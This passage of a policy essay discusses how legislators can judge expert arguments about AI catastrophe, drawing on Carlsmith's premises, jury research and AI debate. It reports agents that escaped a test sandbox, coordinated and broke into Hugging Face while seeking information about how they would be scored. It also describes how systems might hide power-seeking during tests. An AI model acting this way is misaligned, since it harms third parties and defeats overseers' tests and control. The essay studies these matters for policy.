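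A different kind of check is whether another source of information shifts people's views in the same direction. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) used 65 proposals from four earlier American deliberative polls, 36 of them about chatbots and the rest about voting, energy, taxes and benefits. Three quarters of the 4,088 American participants discussed one of these topics with one of six AI models, for ten minutes on average, and the others talked to a model about travel. Proposals that had gained support in the polls also tended to gain it after the policy conversations, and there was no such link in the travel group.

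This counts somewhat against the idea that social pressure drives the results of deliberative polls, since nobody was in the chat to impress. It is weaker evidence that the participants moved towards the truth. The models learned from much the same books and articles that briefing writers would consult, so the models and the briefing may agree only because they share a slant. Hewitt and colleagues were using the polls as a standard for judging the AI models, and didn't set out to test the polls.

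In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans also shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, but after the AI conversations it was practically unchanged. This difference matters for a polarised subject. Hewitt and colleagues suspect that the models may have been telling people what they wanted to hear, though they didn't test this. Until someone does, a parliament shouldn't assume that a chatbot can replace deliberation among people who disagree.

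### Values for citizens, diagnosis for specialists

Even a well-run panel is better at some jobs than others. *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (Xiyue, 2026) divides the work of governing AI into four tasks. Citizens would say what society values and how much risk it should accept in pursuing those values. Specialists would diagnose technical incidents, because this takes speed and training and the details may be too dangerous to share widely. In an emergency, officials would choose the response within limits that citizens had set beforehand. Afterwards, citizens would review whether the institutions had acted legitimately.

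The plan is attractive because each group contributes what it knows best. It also suits the slow pace of an assembly, which can't meet in the middle of a crisis but can set the conditions a year earlier under which officials may order a company to shut a system down.

Citizens can decide how much risk to accept, but applying their limit requires an estimate of how much risk there is. Suppose a panel decides that society should tolerate at most a 1% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI. The sceptics who put that chance at 0.1% will say development can continue, and the worried experts who put it at 25% will say it must stop. Only a limit below 0.1% or above 25% would lead both groups to the same conclusion. With any limit in between, the decision still depends on which experts the government believes.

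Values also affect which facts reach the panel. Someone has to decide whether a briefing should count only human extinction as a catastrophe or also a permanent loss of control, and whether to give a speculative danger two pages or twenty. Hewitt and colleagues admit that the experts who choose the material for deliberative polls can't do so from a "view from nowhere". Reviewing institutions raises the same problem. To judge whether a regulator was reckless, citizens need to know what it could reasonably have foreseen, and experts will probably disagree about that too.

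A parliament can avoid some of these problems by asking a panel what the government should do while competent experts still disagree by a factor of 250, rather than asking it for a percentage. The citizens might say that a company must convince independent evaluators that a system is safe before releasing it, or that the government must demonstrate a danger before restricting anything. Either answer is a judgement about who should bear the consequences of a mistake, and citizens can make it after hearing both sides without working out which is right.

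## Fifth view: discount long arguments and act on what can be shown

Some people refuse to be moved by a long argument about AI, however good it sounds. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander defends that response in the Slate Star Codex post *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's eccentric rewriting of ancient history and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed obviously correct too, and so did the rebuttals to the rebuttals. He broke out of this cycle by reading other cranks, some of them almost as persuasive as Velikovsky. Their theories contradicted each other, so at least some of the arguments that had convinced him were wrong. Alexander decided that he couldn't judge arguments about ancient history and would believe the archaeology professors instead. He calls this policy *epistemic learned helplessness*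 and thinks it is right for someone who finds every skilled argument convincing.

The odds arithmetic for expert testimony also applies here. If arguments for false claims sound as convincing as arguments for true ones, a convincing argument multiplies the odds by 1, and the listener's estimate should not change. Suppose a committee member does slightly better, and finds 80% of arguments for true claims convincing and 60% of arguments for false ones. A convincing argument then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, which raises a starting probability of 1% to only about 1.3%.

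Alexander trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and stops doing so only in fields he knows little about where deceptive arguments are common. He also admits that only people who keep following arguments can discover that something basic is wrong. He could fall back on the archaeologists because they agree about Velikovsky, but AI researchers don't agree about the risk of catastrophe, so a legislator who stops listening to arguments is left with whatever seemed normal beforehand.

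### What a chain of steps does to confidence

AI sceptics often give the number of steps in an argument as a second reason for doubt. If a conclusion needs six steps and a listener is 90% sure of each, given the ones before it, the listener should be only 53% sure of the conclusion (0.9⁶ ≈ 0.53). At 70% per step, the figure is 12%.

| Confidence in each step | 2 steps | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
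| 99% | 98% | 94% | 89% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% | 28% |
| 70% | 49% | 12% | 1% |

The top row shows that length does little harm if the steps are secure. A reader who is 99.9% sure of each step in a hundred-step mathematical proof can still be about 90% sure of its conclusion, but nobody can be 99.9% sure of a step about how future machines will behave.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith did this arithmetic for AI while he was at Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI safety research. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers what he calls APS systems. These systems outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. They also make and carry out plans, and they accurately understand what gaining power would achieve. Each probability below assumes that the premises above it are true.

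| By 2070 | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
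| Their power-seeking permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% |

Carlsmith uses "existential catastrophe" to mean, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilization. He called his 5% estimate highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. When he tried low and high probabilities for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%. He also warned that most of his friends and colleagues already worried about AI, which is an example of the insider problem.

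Twelve people reviewed the argument, and their overall probabilities ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%, with a median of about 3%. One reviewer gave the third premise 0.1% and another gave it 80%. In 2023, 21 superforecasters also reviewed it and arrived at 1%. They were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about each of the first three premises and much more optimistic about the last three. For example, they gave the fifth premise 5%, while he gave it 40%. They seem to have expected people to contain the trouble before it became permanent, much as the optimists on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting. A committee that saw only the totals, Carlsmith's 5% and the superforecasters' 1%, would not have known that this was the main disagreement.

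### Is the discount fair?

Yudkowsky calls this way of reasoning the *multiple-stage fallacy*. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and multiplied them to get about 2%. After Trump had passed four stages, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave 74%.

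Silver had probably estimated the later stages without considering what passing the earlier ones would reveal. A candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than he looked. The same mistake can make a large difference to estimates of AI risk. Suppose AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and disaster requires six steps, each with a 90% chance if AI is hard to control and a 50% chance if it is easy. The chance of disaster is the average of 0.9⁶ and 0.5⁶, or 27%. Giving every step its average chance of 70% and multiplying produces only 12%. After five steps have happened, the sixth has about an 88% chance.

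This reply is a good objection to multiplying probabilities carelessly, but Carlsmith made each estimate conditional on the earlier premises. Yudkowsky answers that people who know to do this still adjust their estimates too little, because they learn less from imagining a surprise than from living through one. Carlsmith accepts that this may have affected his numbers.

Yudkowsky also says that people avoid probabilities near 0% or 100%, so anyone can make a claim look unlikely by dividing it into enough steps. This is plausible, but he offers little evidence. One of his examples is Silver's forecast, which is memorable because it failed. The other is Jeff Kaufman's estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people who have died in the hope of reviving them. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and asked for more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy,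 which seems reasonable.

Carlsmith tried a version with only three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is a weak check, since he already knew the answer from the longer version and was trying to be consistent. He also points out that a short argument can hide steps. People can also manipulate an estimate upward by listing many routes to disaster. Ten independent routes at 5% each give a 40% chance of disaster. A committee can protect itself by asking a witness for a direct estimate of the overall probability as well as the product of the probabilities for each step. One of Carlsmith's reviewers gave six answers that multiply to about 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%.

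One reason for such a gap is that a conclusion can be true even if a premise is false. Systems less capable than those Carlsmith describes might seek power, or people might build dangerous ones out of curiosity. His product is therefore a lower bound even for this kind of catastrophe, and he thought the other routes added a percentage point or two. His estimate also excludes disasters in which people misuse AI that does what they tell it. This reply succeeds, but anyone who makes it still has to say what the other routes are and how likely they are.

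Nate Soares, the reviewer who gave more than 77%, objected that many things must go right for humanity to survive. Developers must find a way to control these systems, and every company must use it and keep using it. If ten companies each had an independent 98% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that all ten would avoid it is about 82%. In Carlsmith's version, by contrast, humanity escapes this catastrophe if any one of the six premises is false. Which account is better depends on facts such as whether one escaped system could do irreparable harm or several safeguards would have to fail first.

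Soares's objection succeeds against anyone who rejects a claim just because the argument for it is long. Suppose one person describes disaster as a chain of six steps, each 70% likely, and another describes safety the same way. Multiplying the steps gives each outcome a probability of about 12%, but one of the two has to happen, so the probabilities should add up to 100%.

A smaller discount is still justified. An argument that depends on all of its premises can't be more probable than the least probable one, so a committee that gives Carlsmith's third premise 10% can't give his whole argument more than 10%, however good the rest is. But the committee should apply the discount only once. Carlsmith's 5% estimate already reflects his doubts about each premise, so a legislator who lowers it because the argument is long is counting those doubts twice.

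It also makes sense to spend the available time on the weakest step, as Thorstad (2026) does in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. Thorstad, the reviewer who gave 0.00002%, accepts that power would help systems with many goals. But he points out that money would help him with many of his own goals, and he still wouldn't rob a bank, because he cares about other things. He says the argument works only if a wide range of systems are likely to pursue power so far that success would permanently disempower humanity, and he thinks nobody has shown this. Simple systems do learn badly wrong goals, but he expects this to happen less as systems become more capable and learn from more varied situations. When he told GPT-4o to suppose its only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral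 reasons.

A chatbot's answer to a hypothetical question is poor evidence of what an agent will do halfway through a difficult task. But outsiders can watch agents do difficult tasks, and this is a better use of a committee's time than counting the premises in an argument.

### Triggers and rules that produce evidence

In policy, the fifth view means asking people who warn of a danger to demonstrate some part of it, and writing laws that don't depend on the rest. One kind of law sets a *trigger*, so that if a system shows a certain capability, a duty follows, such as tighter security or a halt to some of the work. Sceptics can vote for this because it has little effect if the capability never appears, and people who are worried can vote for it because the duty will apply without another long debate.

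AI companies already have triggers of their own. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI said in August 2026 that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold because it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks by itself. The company paused some internal work with Astra until stronger security controls were in place.

But a company can change its own rules. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause at certain points, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A law is harder for companies to drop, though they can still argue about whether it applies. In February 2026 a watchdog group alleged that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex.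 Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI disputed this and called the wording of its own safety framework ambiguous. A trigger works best if somebody other than the company decides whether the model has reached it.

Other rules produce evidence. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. They must also send the office regular assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of their own models, and violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to O'Melveny, a law firm. Members of the public can report incidents too. *SB 53* exempts the incident reports from California's public records law, so officials will see them but voters and outside researchers may not.

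### The break-in of July 2026

An incident soon tested that law. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, and had switched off the safety filters that normally stop them. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack itself, days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to its own test. Mission Local reported that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and 700 of them joined the attack.

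The break-in could be shown to have happened without a long argument, but the reporting rule did not apply to it. KQED reports that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. A state emergency official told a hearing in August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily and has since asked California for a tougher law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

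A rule meant to give early warning should therefore cover near misses, including those that happen during tests. Voluntary disclosure also makes candid companies look worse than silent ones. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days of OpenAI's announcement, and it is unclear how many other companies have had one.

The meaning of the break-in was much less clear than the event itself. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), said the system had "not gone rogue", because it had done what OpenAI asked and cheated along the way. One of the outside investigators thought that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the break-in was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. By October, Higgins (2026) was arguing in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that OpenAI had failed to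 restrict its agents properly and that journalists had uncritically accepted the industry's story about how powerful the agents were. Officials had trouble even with the basic facts. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model, when the company was testing it internally.

Expert investigation did settle some of this. Early reports said the agents were trying to steal the answers to their test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that most of the attackers were instead looking for information about how an automated program would score them. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had spent six days investigating at OpenAI. Higgins's complaint about industry stories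 has less force against their findings, although the investigators depended on OpenAI for access. METR has since called for deeper investigations into whether particular training caused the behaviour and whether OpenAI's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months.

The break-in counts against Thorstad's hope that models which can explain why a shortcut is wrong will rarely take it, but it doesn't prove the long argument. The agents were trying to get information about a test, which is far from seeking control over humanity, and the damage was nowhere near Carlsmith's $1 trillion.

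Legislators don't have to choose an interpretation before they act. If Woodward is right, companies should isolate their tests better and report failures, and if the alarmed investigator is right, they should do at least that. A rule triggered by a model's capabilities could have required better isolation before July. Barry (2026), in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face*, notes that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already led people to expect that the best models could carry out such an attack. The interpretations lead to different conclusions about more drastic measures, such as stopping the training of more capable models, and to decide on those a committee would again have to weigh expert arguments.

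### Dangers that give no early demonstration

A serious objection to the fifth view is that some dangers may stay hidden until it is too late. Carlsmith describes how a system with long-term goals might behave well for years after its release, because openly seeking power would risk detection and correction, and then seek power once the risk was worth taking. Progress might also be so fast that there is little time between the first clear demonstration of a danger and the disaster.

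If dangerous systems can conceal the danger during a test, passing is weak evidence of safety. Suppose a committee thinks there is a 10% chance that a system is dangerous, that a safe system always passes the test, and that a dangerous one passes 80% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the system is dangerous is 0.08/0.98, or about 8%. The test is still worth running because only a dangerous system can fail it, but the committee should be almost as concerned after a pass as it was before.

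One answer is to set triggers earlier, on abilities that a system would need to cause a catastrophe or hide its intentions. For example, a regulator could require more safeguards once a model can reliably tell a test from real use, before anyone has caught one exploiting the difference. Another is to require the company to provide positive evidence that a system is safe, rather than accepting a lack of demonstrated harm.

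Both answers bring back some of the long argument. A legislator who has never heard why a system might hide its behaviour has no reason to care whether it can recognise a test. But measuring that ability is much easier to justify than banning anyone from building the system.

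## Can lay people tell the better expert argument?

The five views disagree about how much a novice can learn from hearing experts argue. People who want legislators to judge the experts themselves, or to discount long arguments, assume that legislators learn little from listening. Citizen panels and contests between opponents make more sense if ordinary people can follow a dispute well enough to notice which side is doing better. Psychologists have mostly tested this on mock jurors, who watch or read an invented trial and give a verdict.

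### Credentials and jargon

Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, showed 54 people from the Princeton area an hour-long video of a trial. A worker claimed that industrial chemicals called PCBs had given him cancer. A biochemist testified for him and an epidemiologist testified for the company. In some versions the biochemist had degrees from famous universities and 45 published articles on cancer, and in others degrees from obscure colleges and far fewer articles. The versions also varied in whether he spoke plainly or used terms like "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology judged that the plain and technical versions conveyed the same information.

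| The worker's expert | Jurors who sided with the worker | Average probability that PCBs caused the illness |
|---|---|---|
| Technical language, strong credentials | 91% | 96% |
| Technical language, weaker credentials | 64% | 49% |
| Plain language, strong credentials | 64% | 53% |
| Plain language, weaker credentials | 83% | 70% |

The biochemist's credentials made no significant difference when he spoke plainly, but when he used jargon, jurors were much more likely to believe him if he was presented as eminent. They also found the eminent biochemist more convincing when he was harder to understand. This is a concern for anyone who runs hearings.

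The experiment was small, and one of its statistics looks wrong. Cooper and colleagues report that chance would produce the gap between 91% and 64% only about one time in a thousand. But those groups had 12 and 16 members, so the percentages represent about 11 of 12 and 10 of 16. Chance would produce a gap that large nearly one time in five. The probability estimates are better evidence, because they differed far more. The jurors also gave their verdicts without discussion, and no lawyer cross-examined the experts.

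Credentials mattered less in a newer and much larger set of experiments. In *The Message or the Messenger* (Gittings, Giffin and Salerno, 2025), 1,853 mock jurors read an expert's testimony about touch DNA, the traces people leave on things they handle. Jurors rated the expertise of an expert with a PhD about 0.2 points higher on a seven-point scale than that of one with a bachelor's degree, but the degree had no consistent effect on verdicts. The only consistent predictor of verdicts was how satisfying jurors found the explanation.

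That advice is useful to a lawyer choosing a witness, but it helps a legislator only if true explanations are more satisfying than false ones. The researchers learned what persuades people, but they kept the substance of the testimony the same in both experiments, so they didn't test whether true explanations are more satisfying or whether people can identify the better argument.

### Which flaws people notice

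To test this, researchers have to make one expert's evidence worse than the other's. *Individual versus group decision making* (Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene, 2017) did this with another version of the PCB case, played to 32 juries of six students. Each expert described a study of rats. One study had a control group, realistic doses and peer review, and the other had none of these. The experts' credentials and fees were similar, so jurors could not use them to tell which study was better.

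Of the 32 juries, 13 agreed on the verdict that the better study supported. About a fifth ran out of time without agreeing, and the rest agreed on the opposite verdict, so the juries that reached a verdict were right only about half the time. The jurors' individual answers look better than this, averaging between 15 and 18 on a scale from 1 to 22 on which anything above 11.5 favours the right verdict. It is hard to see how both sets of figures can be correct, so the count of 13 may be wrong.

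In half the juries, a lawyer used cross-examination to point out what was wrong with the weak study. Those jurors were surer of the right verdict, and discussing the case made them surer still. In the other half, the lawyer attacked only the experts' credentials, fees and history of testifying. Discussion didn't help those juries, and jurors who dislike thinking hard may have ended up further from the right verdict. The students could take a flaw into account once someone had pointed it out, but they were much worse at finding it themselves.

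Lay people can miss some flaws in expert evidence, even with the help of cross-examination. In *I Spy with My Little Eye* (2010), 223 people eligible for jury service read about a psychologist's study of memory. They rated it lower when it had no control group, but not when the groups differed in something besides what was being tested, or when the experimenter's expectations could have influenced the results. According to psychologist Margaret Bull Kovera's summary of this research, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, cross-examination helped jurors see the problem with a missing control group, but not with a test that failed to measure what it was supposed to measure. In an experiment with 192 mock jurors, described in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, well-informed questioning didn't help jurors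 judge whether a psychological test was valid or reliable.

Calling a second expert can make matters worse. Levett and Kovera found in *The effectiveness of opposing expert witnesses for educating jurors* that an opposing expert made jurors sceptical of all the expert testimony, good and bad. A legislative hearing could easily have the same effect. A member who hears one professor predict disaster and another dismiss it may conclude that no expert knows the answer, which in practice helps the side that wants the government to do nothing.

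Opposing experts are more effective when they are specific. Kovera reports that jurors made better use of a critique when the critic used a visual aid to explain each flaw and why it undermined the conclusion. In *Juries Judging Science*, Hans (2025) describes how a defence expert could neutralise the prosecution's fingerprint evidence by saying that the print in question was too poor to identify anyone. Testimony about the error rates of fingerprinting in general was less effective. A committee should therefore ask a sceptic which step of the argument about AI fails and why, and give less weight to a general warning that people have often been wrong about technology.

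Lay people can also misinterpret statistics. Hans describes the *prosecutor's fallacy*, in which people hear that only 1% of the population would match a DNA sample and conclude that a defendant who matches is 99% likely to be guilty. But in a city of 100,000 people, 1,000 would match. Legislators could make the same mistake about a safety test. Suppose 1% of AI systems are dangerous and all of those fail the test, while only 1% of safe systems fail it. Legislators might conclude that a system that fails is 99% likely to be dangerous, when the probability is about 50%.

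### Real juries

Real jurors have more time than the volunteers in these experiments, and their verdicts have consequences. Since the 1960s, researchers have asked judges what verdict they would have given in cases that juries decided. In the best-known study, judge and jury agreed in 78% of criminal trials and 78% of civil ones. Hans notes that judges and juries disagree about as often in simple cases as in complex ones. If juries were going wrong because they couldn't follow the evidence, they should disagree with judges more often in complex cases. But judges have trouble with science too, so judge and jury may sometimes agree because they made the same mistake.

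The sociologist Richard Lempert reviewed 13 complex trials, on subjects such as polluted groundwater and junk bonds, that scholars or journalists had examined closely. He rated 11 of the verdicts as highly or moderately defensible. In one asbestos case, the jury heard that the plaintiffs' lung disease gets worse over time, and compensated all of them as if they would become as ill as the sickest. The defence had called no witness to explain that the disease varies from person to person. The jurors could not have learned this by deliberating more carefully, just as a committee can't discover an objection that none of its witnesses mentions.

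Arizona lets jurors put questions to witnesses, and researchers there filmed jury deliberations in 50 civil trials. *A Window into Juror Thinking* (Diamond, Rose and colleagues, 2006) reports that jurors asked experts 257 questions, of which only 15 were about credentials or experience. Experts usually describe their background before they testify, which must explain part of this. But many of the other questions were good. One juror asked an engineer how he could be sure that a man had hit his shoulder in a crash without knowing the man's weight or how he was sitting. A juror needs no engineering knowledge to ask that, and the question exposes an assumption the witness may have made.

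The films also showed jurors who understood the evidence well explaining it to the others, and these jurors tended to have the most influence. For *Jurors' Evaluations of Expert Testimony*, Ivković and Hans (2003) interviewed 55 jurors from seven civil trials, who said they had weighed both the expert and what the expert said. People don't always know what persuaded them, but the films support this account.

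Real juries therefore look considerably better than mock ones. Much of the difference may come from the subject matter, since 47 of the 50 Arizona trials were ordinary claims for injury or damage. Jurors already know a lot about car accidents and back injuries but far less about how training shapes a neural network's goals, so on that subject they would be closer to the students with the rat studies.

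Lay people may also have an opinion before they hear the arguments. In an experiment that Hans describes, supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies, one finding that it deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. Each side thought the study it agreed with was more convincing, and reading both left them further apart in their views. Knowing more science doesn't reliably prevent this. In one study of attitudes to climate change, the most scientifically literate people were also the most biased.

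### Easy reading and looking things up

Most legislators will read the argument about AI in a briefing or an article that an aide has tried to make easy to read. Psychologists call the drawback of this the *easiness effect*. In *When science becomes too easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017), lay people read scientific articles written either for the public or for experts. They agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgement of those claims.

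A simple article usually leaves out the qualifications and competing results that would show readers how much they don't know. Together with the PCB trial, this leaves a committee to choose between jargon, which pushes people to rely on credentials, and plain language, which encourages them to trust a judgement they may not be equipped to make. Plain language is still better because a listener can ask a question about it, but a good briefing should also list what it has simplified and who disputes it.

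Professional fact-checkers handle unfamiliar claims differently. In *Lateral Reading and the Nature of Expertise*, Wineburg and McGrew watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians with doctorates and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate websites. In one task, participants compared the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, with the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, compared with half of the historians and a fifth of the students.

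The historians and students mostly stayed on each site and studied it closely, and the small group's site looked respectable. The fact-checkers soon left that site to search for what others said about the organisation, a habit called *lateral reading*, and learned more about the site despite reading less of it.

This is good evidence for judging sources before arguments, at least when one source has something to hide. A legislator's aide who spends five minutes looking up an unfamiliar AI institute before reading its 80-page report may learn that a single company funds it. But the websites task had a clear answer that a search could reveal. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun disagree about AI risk, and both have won the Turing Award, so looking up their credentials doesn't settle which of them to believe.

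### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 about 180 people came to a public event at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its co-author Nate Soares, one of the reviewers of Carlsmith's argument, is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event.

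The survey repeated the question about extinction or permanent disempowerment that AI researchers had answered in 2023, but told people to assume that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of people didn't change their answer. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates the change because people chose between seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the medians are the midpoints of those ranges.

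| Earlier exposure to the argument | People | Moved up | Stayed | Moved down | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

Confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and by 0.80 among those who had heard only a little about the argument before. One other person had heard nothing about it. Before the event, people gave similar estimates whether or not they knew the argument well, but afterwards the newcomers were more worried.

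These people had chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title, and before it began their median was already ten times the AI researchers' 5%, so their answers are weak evidence of how the public, or a legislature, would react. The survey also had no control group. In the Stanford polls, people who only answered the same questions twice changed their answers too. But random changes should go in both directions, and at Harvard 29 people moved up and six moved down. The event probably did cause most of the rise, by persuading people or by making them feel that a higher number was expected. The survey also asked about earlier exposure only after the talk, when people who had just heard a lot of new material might rate their previous knowledge lower.

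The experts' answers are the weakest part. The two people who moved down had both described themselves as experts, but Kestin and Soares call the evidence for a trend weak.

If the result for newcomers holds up, it has two possible explanations. The argument may be good, and people who had already heard it had already adjusted their estimates. Or it may have weaknesses that only experienced listeners can see, as Goldman's account of novices would predict. Experienced people gave similar estimates to newcomers before the event, which counts somewhat against the second explanation, although all of them had chosen to come. A second event with an equally skilled sceptic would help. If newcomers then lowered their estimates by 12 points and were just as confident, the change would measure the speaker's skill and would not show which speaker was right.

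### Debates with a less informed judge

AI researchers care whether novices can judge experts because people may soon have to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie.

In the usual test, debaters who have read a long story argue about the answer to a question on it, and the judge sees only the passages they quote. In early experiments in 2022, debates of just one or two rounds didn't help people choose the right answer, but longer debates did. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), people who judged debates between humans were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% for those who heard from a single adviser who was equally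 likely to argue for the right or the wrong answer.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues replaced the debaters with language models. Human judges answered 88% of questions correctly, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Judges did better when the debaters were more persuasive. This counts against the fear that skilled advocates cancel each other out, at least when judges can check their quotations.

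The stories are fiction, so judges had no stake in the answers. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used factual claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already had strong opinions. Judges assessed the claims after talking to either two AI advisers on opposite sides or a single one. Debate improved accuracy by about ten points overall. Judges with mainstream beliefs gained about 15 points, and sceptical judges gained about five.

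This is the best evidence for letting novices hear both sides, and it should make a committee reluctant to take advice from one expert at a time. But all these questions had known answers, and in the reading exercise a quotation can also settle a dispute over what a character said. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used weaker AI models as judges. The judges did clearly better with a debate than when answering alone if the debaters had a text the judges couldn't see. The results were mixed on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where there was no hidden text.

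Forecasts about AI are more like the second kind of task. The two sides often accept the same facts and disagree about what follows from them. For example, everyone agreed that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but experts disagreed about whether the agents had gone rogue. No quotation could have settled that disagreement, and no one marks a committee's choice right or wrong afterwards.

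### A flaw that nobody can find

Long arguments create a further problem for debate, which Barnes and Christiano (2020) called the *obfuscated arguments problem* in *Debate update*. A dishonest debater presents an argument with a hundred steps, one of which is false, and may not know which one. The honest debater is sure that the conclusion is wrong but cannot find the false step, because each step looks fine.

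Suppose the judge has time to check only one step and asks the honest debater to choose it. If the honest debater can't tell which step is false, they will pick it one time in a hundred. The other 99 times, the judge will check a sound step and probably side with the liar. The judge could reject any argument whose mistakes would be this hard to find, but then an honest debater could not defend some true conclusions that also need long arguments.

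A researcher can sincerely believe a long argument that AI will cause a catastrophe, or that current safety methods will be enough, when the argument contains a mistake that neither the researcher nor the critics can find. A critic who says "I can't tell you which step is wrong, but I don't believe the conclusion" may therefore be right, even though the answer sounds evasive.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a way to debate a long argument without having to find the mistake in it. One system, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller ones, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true. The prover then challenges one of these probabilities as too high or too low, and the two debate that smaller claim in the same way. The estimator can allow for a hidden mistake by giving every step slightly less than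 full certainty. If it gives each of a hundred steps a 99% chance of being right, and treats the chances of error as independent, the whole argument has only about a 37% chance of being right.

They proved that an honest debater can win under these rules without doing much more work than its opponent, but the proof only holds if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts don't change the probability of the conclusion much. A chain of a hundred steps that all have to be true is not stable, because raising the probability of each step from 99% to 99.9% would raise that of the conclusion from 37% to 90%. An argument with several independent lines of support is more stable, because its conclusion can still hold if one of them fails.

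A committee can use this test without any AI by asking a witness which premises could be false without changing the conclusion. If the witness says none could, the committee should expect its own estimate to be rough, whichever side the witness is on.

### An experiment that would settle more of it

None of these experiments has people judge arguments and sources on the same set of disputes. Researchers could do this with technical disputes that were settled recently and that few outsiders have heard of, together with forecasts about AI that will prove right or wrong within a few months. They would assign people at random to one of four groups:

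- people who get only the question
- people who get the experts' names, funding and past predictions, and may look up anything else about them
- people who get both experts' arguments and their replies to each other, without names
- people who get all of this

An experiment to test this should include some disputes that take two steps to follow and others that take a dozen. A skilled debater should argue for the wrong side half the time, so that the researchers can separate the effect of skill from the effect of being right. Participants would give a probability and say how confident they were, and the researchers would score them once the answers were known. Detecting an improvement from 60% to 70% correct would require about 350 people per group if each person judged one dispute. The researchers would also need dozens of disputes, since one misleading case could fool everybody who read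 it.

If people who read the arguments do better than people who look up the experts' records, even on long disputes, hearings should spend more time on the substance. If the readers' advantage disappears as the arguments get longer while their confidence keeps rising, legislators would do better to check witnesses' records and ask for something shorter that they can test. Neither result would show who is right about extinction, because the researchers could only use questions whose answers can be checked, and nobody could check the answer after an extinction.

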